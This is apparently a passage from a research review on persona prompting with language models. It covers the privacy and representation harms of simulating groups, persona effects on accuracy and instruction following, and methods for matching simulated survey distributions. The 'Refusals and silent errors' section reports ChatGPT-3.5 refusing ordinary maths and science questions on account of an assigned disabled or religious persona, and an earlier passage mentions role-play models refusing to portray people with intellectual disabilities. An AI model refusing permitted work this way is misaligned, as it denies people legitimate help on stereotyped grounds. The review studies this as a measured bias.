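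Simulating real people also puts their privacy at risk. In the inequality survey, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, and adding eight survey answers raised this to 90%. Aspen Wang and colleagues found the largest errors for religion and ethnic origin, which are among the most sensitive facts in such a record.

Other objections concern who speaks for a group. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, use the term "epistemic injustice" for systematically misrepresenting certain groups as sources of knowledge. Angelina Wang and colleagues connect this with a long history of people speaking for others. For instance, relatives and carers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have also studied blindness by blindfolding sighted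 people instead of recruiting blind participants. A model that portrays a group as outsiders see it would continue this practice on a larger scale, and a role-play model that refuses to play people with intellectual disabilities leaves them out.

They also object to treating identity as fixing how a person talks. GPT-4 opened its answers with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. Demographic labels aren't necessary if the aim is only to collect varied ideas, such as possible misuses of an app. In every model the team tested, personas based on something else, such as short invented biographies or star signs, produced at least as wide a range of answers.

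Part of this argument would hold even if simulations became accurate, because someone would still be deciding that certain people need not be asked. How much this matters depends on the use. Angelina Wang and colleagues consider it most serious for questions about what it is like to belong to a group, which depend on members' own experience. They are less concerned about labelling tasks, pilot studies that will be followed up with human participants, and research that would distress real participants.

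Defenders of simulation can reply that human surveys miss minorities too, since some groups are hard to reach and a national poll may include only a few dozen of their members. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) suggests that simulated respondents might reduce such errors. Cheap online polls also attract people who click through at random or lie about who they are, and *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that no single method reliably removes them. These respondents distort results most for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population and 1% of everyone else wrongly ticks its box, about half of the people recorded as members don't belong to it.

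This is a fair criticism of bad polls, but it is a weaker argument for simulations than it seems, because models learn from the same incomplete record, which contains little from people who are seldom online. When González-Bustamante and Verelst compared simulated Chileans with a high-quality survey, accuracy on questions about trust exceeded 90%, but the match was best for people aged 45 to 59, a group pollsters don't struggle to find. A survey organisation that has too few members of a group can recruit more and publish a margin of error in the meantime. Simulating more members adds no information about the group, and measuring the model's error would still require asking real members.

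## Side effects on reasoning, accuracy and instruction following

Persona prompts can also affect tasks such as arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on the persona. A language model produces text that fits its prompt, and the text that best fits a particular speaker may be a wrong answer. A developer who gives a maths tutor a cheerful personality could therefore cause it to make more mistakes without expecting to.

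On the inference account, a persona could lower accuracy by changing how much weight the model gives to different kinds of writer. Suppose specialists answer a chemistry question correctly 90% of the time and other people 50%. If the model gives specialists 70% of the weight with no persona, it will be right 78% of the time. A persona that seldom appears in text about chemistry might reduce that weight to 20%, and accuracy would fall to 58%, although the chemistry stored in the model's parameters would be the same. A persona could change effort and judgement in the same way. A bored teenager would probably write out fewer steps than a professor, and models often make more mistakes when they skip steps.

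Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found some evidence that models answer more accurately when given a more educated persona. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in maths, logic and factual knowledge, using personas that ranged from "uneducated" to graduate level. Each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole range, though the graduate persona didn't fit the trend.

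The same models also did worse when the prompt gave them a name or a favourite colour, by almost 30 points in the worst case. A person's favourite colour is unrelated to their skill at algebra, so a persona must also affect answers in ways that the speaker's likely knowledge can't explain. The usual drop was smaller, since the 30-point figure comes from the worst of several names or colours on one task, but irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average.

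Any change of wording can alter a model's answers, so Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation in all seven models and on all five datasets.

### Refusals and silent errors

The best-known evidence of harm is from 2023 models. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 24 datasets, covering subjects such as physics, law, medicine and programming, under 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. They averaged each result over three wordings of the persona prompt and three runs. The baseline was the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

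These are some of the results for the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5:

| Persona | Datasets with a significant drop (of 24) | Share of errors that were refusals to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physically disabled person | 23 | 58% |
| Religious person | 21 | 49% |
| Atheist | 20 | 35% |
| Trump supporter | 12 | under 11% |
| African person | 4 | under 11% |
| Woman | 0 | under 11% |

The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than an able-bodied one. This is a relative drop, so a score of 60% would become about 40%. Some drops on single datasets were much larger, such as the religious persona's 69% drop from the "human" baseline on college chemistry.

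Many of the refusals gave the persona as the reason. One began "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". When the researchers asked the model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered no.

Refusals are easier to notice than wrong answers. To isolate the wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had answered. Large gaps remained. On college maths, for example, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona. Chance probably inflated that gap, because it was the most extreme of many comparisons and came from a single run on about 100 questions.

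The prompts may have contributed to some of this. One of the three wordings told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which could lead it to imagine what the persona can't do. That doesn't excuse the assumption that disabled people can't do chemistry. The atheist persona also fell significantly below the baseline on 20 datasets, although it did much better than the religious persona in natural science and computing. This drop doesn't match any familiar stereotype about ability. The model may have treated any persona defined by its beliefs as someone who talks about those beliefs instead of chemistry.

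Telling the model not to stereotype did little to help. On history questions, the gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas was 71% without such an instruction and 76% with the best of eleven general instructions. Changing the persona to "a physically disabled historian" cut the gap to 2.5%. This fits the inference account, since "historian" specifies what the speaker knows. Naming a field of expertise is of little use, though, for an assistant that has to answer questions on any subject.

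### Newer models

The problem already varied between models in 2023. With GPT-4-Turbo, 42% of the personas did significantly worse on at least one dataset, while with the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, all of them did.

Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested later models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B played a card game, did chores in a simulated house, shopped online, ran system commands and queried databases under 23 personas. The largest drops were in the card game:

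| Card-game score | No persona | Black | White | From Africa | From America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 45.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 45.5 | 49.6 |

Scores on databases and system commands changed much less. Cao and colleagues attribute the drops to human stereotypes interfering with the agents' decisions. The table supports this only weakly, because the White persona was the worst of these four for Qwen3 and the best for DeepSeek.

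Part of the loss may also have a simpler cause, which is the extra text in the persona condition. That condition began with an exchange, absent from the baseline, in which the assistant accepted its role and offered to answer questions. Scores in the card game fell for 17 of the 18 combinations of model and race or origin, as we might expect if the extra text did some of the damage. Including a neutral persona would have tested this. However, the extra text wouldn't explain the 32-point difference between DeepSeek's White and African personas.

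The evidence for a gender stereotype is even weaker. With a male persona, GPT-4o-mini got 88% of its baseline score on household chores. But every household score in the main results is an even number, which suggests that there were only 50 tasks. If so, the model failed three more tasks with the male persona than with no persona.

Other recent results also vary by task and model. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) reports that personas of different social status had clearly different preferences but reasoned in much the same way, and that the low-status ones scored higher. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that models' style of reasoning was very hard to change with a persona. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found that some demographic labels, mostly "Black" and "Older", made agents less likely to change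 their answers, mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families.

So demographic personas still affect performance in models from 2024 and 2025, but the effects no longer follow a clear, predictable pattern. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Do expert roles make answers more accurate?

If a persona can lower accuracy by implying ignorance, an expert role might raise it. By mid-2023, guides to ChatGPT recommended "Act as a…" prompts, and several research papers had reported gains. In one, a model did better at coin-flip puzzles when told it was a coin. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models, and some never tested the model without a persona, so they couldn't show that the role had helped.

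*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that assigned a role with prompts that didn't, using 162 roles and 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. In tests on open models from four families, no role significantly improved accuracy. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than those that didn't.

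Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy considerably, but most of that gain may be luck. If five roles each had an independent 60% chance of being right, at least one would be right 99% of the time, even though no role was more accurate than the others. The gain is useful only if someone can pick the right role in advance, and the team's automatic methods often did no better than choosing at random.

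Later tests of expert roles have given only slightly better results. In *Principled Personas*, expert roles did not lower performance on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best results came from experts matched to each question, such as "an expert in ancient history". With these, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks. But with even more specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

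Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation.

These results give no good reason to add an expert role to a factual question. Professional roles such as lawyer are close to the default end of the Assistant Axis, so they may not change the model much.

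### When a role helps with style or depth

Expert roles help more when a request has many acceptable answers. A question such as "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" has one right answer, and a role can't improve on it if the model would already give it. A request for advice on chest pain leaves open what to mention, how cautious to be and which terms to use. A role can affect all of these choices by drawing on what the model already knows, but it can't supply a missing fact.

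Hu and colleagues tested expert personas on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests for which another model scores the answers out of ten. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, and also helped with writing. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for maths. In one example, the model had to work out how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one gives a total below 3. With a maths expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3.

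The researchers conclude that personas help with skills from post-training, such as format and tone, and damage knowledge from pretraining. This is a useful rule of thumb, but they partly fitted it to the results. For example, they count logical reasoning among the abilities that personas damage, but when reasoning scores rose by 0.40, they credited the gain to better structure. MT-Bench also has only ten questions per category, so the small changes may be noise.

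In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 open questions. They compared three conditions, which were no role, a general expert role, and a specialist role chosen to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| | No role | General expert | Matched specialist |
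|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |

The gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancelled out, so the overall averages were almost equal. The matched specialist scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Someone who asks how interest rates affect inflation usually wants a plain answer, but the specialist's answers tended to be longer, with more jargon and caveats. The judge was a language model, so part of the gain in depth may come from it scoring answers higher for sounding expert.

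### The same request with and without a role

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of this trade-off. Ji, Lee and colleagues searched two collections of real chatbot conversations for requests in which the user assigned a role and then set a task. They prepared two versions of each request that differed only in whether they included the role, and added the same strict constraints to both, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. Another model then played the user for the rest of the conversation, which lasted up to five turns.

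Eight models each handled about 1,340 of these pairs. A program checked whether the answers met the constraints. A language model scored everything else from 1 to 5, using checklists based on the version without the role, so answers earned no credit for sounding in character. The last column shows the change in the score for avoiding unsupported specifics. A negative number means the role made the answers worse.

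| Model | Constraints met: no role → role | Expert depth: no role → role | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | 2.56 → 3.55 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | 2.84 → 3.76 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | 2.93 → 3.91 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | 3.24 → 4.20 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | 3.45 → 3.83 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | 3.26 → 3.25 | −0.05 |
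| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | 3.28 → 3.80 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | 1.99 → 2.04 | −0.04 |

Expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models, but Claude and Llama showed no significant gain. One request was for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it addressed the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. Three human annotators scored a sample of the answers and largely agreed with the automatic judge about depth.

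Strict instruction following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. An answer fails this test if it breaks any constraint, so the drop looks larger than it would for each constraint separately. With two independent constraints per request, a fall from 92% to 75% on each would take the share of fully compliant answers from 85% to 56%, which is about what happened in the largest Qwen model. Adjusting for length barely changed the drop, so longer answers don't explain it. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its outer format.

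All eight models met the constraints in 75% to 89% of cases without a role, but in only 52% to 60% with one. Models of such different ability would not normally converge like this. Some constraints may have been much harder to meet in combination with a role, although Ji and colleagues tried to discard any that conflicted with the task. Repeating the test with separately written prompts would show whether a drop this large is typical.

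The evidence is weaker for unsupported specifics, which are details such as statistics, studies and institutions that the model states without any basis in the conversation. With a role, the score for avoiding them fell significantly in five models, rose in GPT-5.4 and didn't change significantly in the other two. The overall decline was no longer significant after adjusting for length. A role seems to add unsupported details mainly by making the answer longer, so asking for a shorter answer might prevent much of the harm. The researchers didn't check the details against outside sources, so some of them may be true.

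### Assistants with a detailed character

These findings may help explain why an assistant with a heavily specified character can give such narrow answers. For example, a camping shop might give its assistant a two-page description of an old mountain guide who tells stories, distrusts gadgets and always warns about the weather. A customer asks for the weight of a tent and wants only the number. Few kinds of writer fit the whole description, and nearly all of them would add an anecdote and a warning. The model has to respond to both the customer's short request and two pages of text that favor a longer answer.

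Ji and colleagues found that a role of only a few words made models break explicit rules more often. The guide's role is much longer, so applying this result to him is an extrapolation. Two other findings suggest that a long description would be worse. Hu and colleagues' long persona reduced accuracy more than their short one, and Zhou and colleagues found that a single trait loses most of its influence inside a detailed profile. A customer's one-line request might lose influence in the same way. Bland requests like this one also carry the greatest risk of caricature.

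Narrow answers become a problem when the persona also determines things the customer has asked to control, such as length or level of detail. A developer can test for this by running the same requests with and without the persona, as Ji and colleagues did.

### A kinder personality isn't necessarily a fairer one

In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) examined whether an honest, agreeable persona makes a model less biased. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 12 personas, one high and one low for each of six personality traits, and measured bias in three ways.

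One test asked questions that had no answerable solution, such as which of two people committed an offence when the text doesn't reveal it. The right response is "unknown". If a model makes errors at rate $e$ and a share $s$ of those errors follow the stereotype, its bias score is

$$100 \times e \times (2s - 1)$$

A model that answers 20% of the questions wrong, with three quarters of those errors following the stereotype, has a bias score of 10. No persona consistently reduced this bias. Low honesty was especially harmful in Llama, where the score reached its maximum of 100 for physical appearance and social class.

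In another test, the models continued sentences about different demographic groups. Personas often made the text more positive, but mostly for all groups, so the gaps between groups stayed about the same. The few exceptions included GPT-4o-mini, where some personas narrowed the gap between racial groups and others widened the gap between religions. A developer who checked only race could conclude that a persona had made the model fairer.

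The last test measured which words the models associated with each group, on a scale where 1 means every association follows the stereotype. With no persona, the three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93, and the personas rarely changed these scores.

Feng and colleagues conclude that personas redistribute bias instead of reducing it. They have good evidence that personas don't reliably reduce bias, but weaker evidence for redistribution. That evidence comes mostly from a few significant changes among 144 comparisons in the sentence test, where about seven would look significant by chance. The personas were short personality descriptions, so longer or different kinds of persona might have other effects.

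### The same persona in different tasks

A persona that works in one kind of task may hardly show in another. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. With each persona, the models filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted about subjects such as family and music. GPT-4o judged which traits the written answers showed. The researchers measured consistency with entropy, where 0 means that a persona always showed the same trait and 1 means that its answers were evenly split.

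Llama-3.3-70B was very consistent for personas that specified a mood (0.07), less so for occupation (0.23) and personality (0.27), and least for politics (0.40). Across the models, consistency was highest in questionnaires, essays and posts. In chat, traits in the persona prompt were not significantly more consistent than traits the prompt didn't mention. The chat result is partly reasonable, because the researchers counted neutral answers as inconsistent, and a real conservative may not mention politics when asked about music. Even so, a developer who checks a persona with a questionnaire can't assume it will show up in conversation.

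The models also gave personas traits that nobody had specified. Qwen-2.5-32B portrayed every occupation except the economist as extraverted, and sad personas as less conscientious than happy ones. Where no stereotype applied, the models tended to be happy, agreeable and conscientious. They also had trouble staying antagonistic or careless when the persona required it, so simulated customers used to rehearse complaint calls may be more pleasant than real ones.

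## Methods for correcting the distribution

A simulated population can have the wrong average, too little disagreement within each group, or gaps between groups that are too large, too small or reversed. Most corrections target one of these errors, and some make another worse. For instance, replacing a fifth of the answers with random ones would usually increase the disagreement within each group but would also shrink every gap between groups by a fifth. Persona effects carry over poorly between models and wordings, so a correction that works for one model needs testing again on another.

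### Changing the wording

The easiest correction is to rewrite the persona prompt. Lutz and colleagues tried their nine types of prompt on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups, each a combination of gender and race or ethnicity. They also answered 100 survey questions as members of eight of these groups.

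Presenting the persona's traits as replies to an interviewer made the self-descriptions less stereotyped, and so did signaling the group with a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez") instead of a label. Both changes reduced the number of marked words in all five models, and in most models they also made the texts within a group more varied. The format also affected the language of the answers. Although every prompt was in English, OLMo-2-32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in another language after direct instructions such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", and none in the interview format. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, writing 13% in another language in the interview format and 8% after a direct instruction.

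The gains on survey questions were smaller. In OLMo-2-7B, the model with the most human-like answers, explicit labels gave a Wasserstein distance from the human answers of 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 in the interview format, while random answers would have scored 0.25. Names scored 0.14 in every format, so they didn't help. A surname may be a weaker signal of the group, which would reduce both stereotypes and real differences. Models can also misread a surname. One described Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

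OLMo-2-7B came far closer to the human answers than Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times its size and did worse than random guessing. The larger model was good at picking a group's most popular answer, so a lack of information about the groups doesn't explain its poor result. But in 88% of cases it gave one option a probability above 99.9%, which leaves almost no disagreement within a group that better wording could bring out.

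Another approach is to randomize the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona for each call. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) propose this remedy in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they gave GPT-4o the same persona and question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs.

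The error is the total variation distance between the simulated and human shares, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. For Pew's question about AI, the narrow simulation gave shares of 80%, 20% and 0%, which is 0.27 from the human 53%, 38% and 9%. On 100 Pew questions, varying the prompt reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Varying only the spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

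Nearly any added spread would help a model this rigid, so Jang and colleagues also checked the gaps between Democrats and Republicans. The simulated gap was in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%, but there were only 25 questions, so the difference is three questions. They don't know why reordering the options changes the answer.

### Asking for the spread directly

A researcher can also skip the simulated people and ask the model what share of a group would choose each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this with two ways of getting the model to behave like a member of the group. One reads the model's probabilities for each option. The other asks for a string of 30 answers in a single reply. The questions covered politics, values in different countries, and how likely people were to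 read particular books. These are the total variation distances from the human answers:

| Model | Probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. The models' own probabilities scored worse than this baseline, while their stated percentages scored clearly better. This also casts some doubt on the finding that OLMo-2-7B outperformed the 70-billion-parameter model, because Lutz and colleagues used probabilities for their main survey results.

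Jang and colleagues found a similar advantage with GPT-4o. Asking once for the population's percentages gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers from 100 separate personas. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their error was lower than the personas' (0.34 against 0.49). The models seem able to estimate fairly well how opinion divides, but unable to reproduce that division one answer at a time. For example, when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls.

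Stated percentages can correct both the average and the spread, but they don't produce individual respondents. Ordinary software can draw individual answers from them, but drawing each question separately loses the correlations between answers. Suppose half the population supports both a carbon tax and a fuel tax and the other half opposes both. With separate draws, about half the simulated people would support one tax and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does.

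The percentages can also be stereotyped. Averaged over five models and 235 books, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of answering that they were "very unlikely" to read a given book, but 33% of real Democrats chose that answer. Adding the group's real answers to the five most similar questions greatly reduced this error and made nearly all the models more accurate overall. When Meister and colleagues asked people to guess the percentages, the guesses had an error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Even so, this is a low standard, because pollsters don't rely on people's guesses about how others would answer.

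*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to open-ended text. Its prompt, as quoted by VentureBeat, is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." In creative writing, this method produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one response directly did.

Zhang and colleagues blame the usual lack of variety on the people who compare answers during preference training, because they tend to favour familiar text. Suppose the reward for an answer $y$ is its quality $r(y)$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log p_0(y)$, where $p_0$ is its probability before this training. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the earlier model. The best solution is then

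$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If three answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. With $\alpha = 2\beta$, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. Asking for five responses avoids this concentration because the most familiar reply to such a request is a list of five different answers.

Preference training can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-7B-v0.3 had none, yet its error when sampling from a stated distribution was 0.45, up from 0.20 in its base model. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that one assistant lost most of its variety while being trained to imitate examples, before any preference training.

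The probabilities in the prompt may not be necessary either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. In Jang and colleagues' tests, asking for a list of one answer brought the original problem back, while asking for a list of five removed most of it.

### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

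Raising the sampling temperature often can't fully correct the distribution because the concentration is too strong. Raising probabilities to the power of 3 has the same effect as a temperature of ⅓, so according to the formula, sampling at a temperature of 3 should undo it. But when Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, getting that result would have required a temperature of about 17, and the software allows a maximum of 2. On survey questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the error only from 0.490 to 0.463.

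Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can adjust them by any amount. Meister and colleagues did this and reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama-3-70B's fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. In longer texts, temperature affects every word, so raising it can make the text incoherent before it produces new ideas. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which higher temperature was weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. Yun, An and colleagues also found in *The Price of Format* that the loss of variety persisted at high temperatures.

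Raising the temperature without limit still couldn't correct the differences between groups. Suppose that in reality 70% of group A and 50% of group B say yes. The table shows what happens to three invented models.

| | Temperature 1: A / B | Temperature 2: A / B | Temperature 3.5: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the gap | 95% / 20% | 81% / 33% | 70% / 40% |
| Erases the gap | 90% / 90% | 75% / 75% | 65% / 65% |
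| Reverses the gap | 20% / 90% | 33% / 75% | 40% / 65% |

At a temperature of 3.5, the first model matches the true value for group A but is still 10 points too low for group B. Raising the temperature further would push group A below its true value. A higher temperature increases within-group variance by moving every answer towards an even split, but it adds no information about either group. In the other two models, therefore, no temperature can separate the groups or put them in the right order.

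### Scoring written answers

Asking for a number may cause some of the narrowness. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked simulated shoppers to rate new personal care products. When GPT-4o had to reply with a number from 1 to 5, it usually chose 3, while most real shoppers chose 4 or 5.

Their method lets the model write a short answer instead, such as "I'd probably buy it, but it's a bit expensive." Another program converts this text into numbers that represent its meaning and compares it with five reference statements, one for each rating. If $s_r$ is the similarity to the statement for rating $r$, the probability of that rating is roughly

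$$p(r) = \frac{s_r - s_{\min}}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})}$$

For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.50 become probabilities of 0%, 7%, 18%, 39% and 36%.

The team tested this on 57 surveys with 9,300 real participants. They scored the match between distributions as 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.26 with direct ratings and 0.88 with this method. The method also ranked the products better, reaching 90% of the correlation expected between two halves of the human sample, compared with about 80% for direct ratings.

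These are large gains, but the spread may not come from differences between shoppers. If a thousand simulated people all wrote the sentence in the example, the method would still report that 39% chose 4 and 36% chose 5. It can therefore produce a realistic distribution from identical answers. The surveys were also unusually alike, with average ratings close to 4.0, so one typical distribution would fit most of them fairly well.

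A further test supports this concern. Removing all demographic details from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the match between distributions from 0.80 to 0.91, but lowered the correlation with the human product rankings from 92% of the achievable level to 50%. A company choosing between two toothpastes needs the ranking, which a realistic distribution does not guarantee. With the details included, the simulated shoppers reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce those by gender, region or ethnicity.

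The team adjusted its reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys, so the results may be better than a new user would get. The authors work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and the personal care company Colgate-Palmolive, which both have a commercial interest in cheap simulated shoppers. An independent test on other products would be more useful than another result from the same data.

Using a second model to sort written answers into categories introduces its own errors. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), the agreement between such a model and a human expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

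### Searching for missing kinds of people

If all the personas are similar, better scoring won't add the people who are missing. Backstory methods address this by having a base model invent many narrators. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a program that generates widely varied personas.

The user describes a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a model suggests two or three scales on which people might differ. A program chooses each persona's position on every scale, and a model then writes the full descriptions. The personas answer a questionnaire, and six metrics measure how well their answers cover the range of possibilities. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the best versions, improved the program over 500 rounds.

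Most of the best programs chose the positions with a formula that spaces points evenly, which prevents the language model from clustering them around the types it generates most often. They also tended to write descriptions in the first person and to specify people's beliefs and how they usually make decisions instead of their childhoods.

The researchers then compared 100 of these personas with 1,000 real people who had taken a Big Five personality test, which played no part in the search. This is how much of the human range each method covered:

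| Source of personas | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|
| Other real people | 91.1% |
| Evolved program | 62.9% |
| Program written by Claude Opus 4.6 for the same purpose | 54.1% |
| Personas based on US demographic statistics | 51.5% |
| Names only | 28.1% |

The evolved program added variety while keeping its personas plausible. Almost all of them (98%) fell within the human range, but together they missed more than a third of it.

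This method corrects a lack of variety among personas, but it doesn't give each type of person the right share of the population. Suppose people who are both very anxious and very disorganised make up 20% of the generated population and 5% of the real one. Giving each of them a weight of 0.25 would correct their total. Paglieri and colleagues point out that users can resample the population this way, but someone has to measure the real share first, and reweighting won't help if the model plays anxious people badly.

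The shares matter less when the goal is to find problems with a product. In a test of a meal delivery service, the evolved personas raised 77% of all the problems that any method found, compared with 62% for the program the search started from. One problem was that a week of meals wouldn't fit in a shared fridge. The program written by Claude found 74%. The gap between 74% and 77% could be due to chance, so a good prompt may provide much of the benefit without the search, which took 25 million model calls.

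### Training on survey answers

Developers can also change the model itself. Training on fictional characters narrowed the populations that Xiao and colleagues tested, but training on real survey results has mostly had the opposite effect.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, built a collection called SubPOP from 3,362 survey questions and the answers of 22 American groups. Each training example contains a question, a group and the share of that group that chose each option. If $p_H$ is the human distribution and $p_\theta$ the model's, training minimises the average of

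$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_i p_H(i) \log \frac{p_H(i)}{p_\theta(i)}$$

The model does best by reproducing a group's whole distribution, so this method can correct both the average and the variance within the group. Because each example names a group, the model can also learn how groups differ.

| Wasserstein distance on new questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best persona prompt | 0.153 | 0.138 |
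| After training | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Resampling the same people | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 46%, but in its main results the distances on these questions fall by 32% to 40% across the four trained models. The gains were about as large on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They also carried over to groups not named in the training data. In Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 47% of the removable gap for groups named in the data and 45% for age groups, which were not. After training on only two levels of education, the model also reproduced the tendency of people with similar education to have similar opinions, which the original model did not. This is the best evidence so far that a method can improve how models reproduce both the differences between groups and the spread within them.

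More than half of the removable error remains in most of these cases, and adding data reduces it slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would lower Mistral-7B's distance to 0.07, which would still leave 60% of the current post-training error. All their questions and groups were American, and they didn't test combinations of groups, such as older Black conservatives.

Later work also found that the training carries over to new subjects. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained models on one topic at a time and tested them on the others, and the match improved for all but one pairing of training and test topics. But the models' free-form answers did not visibly change, so a model that has learned to fill in questionnaires realistically may still write like the default assistant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion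 in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out too varied for a given dataset, and that training can correct this too.

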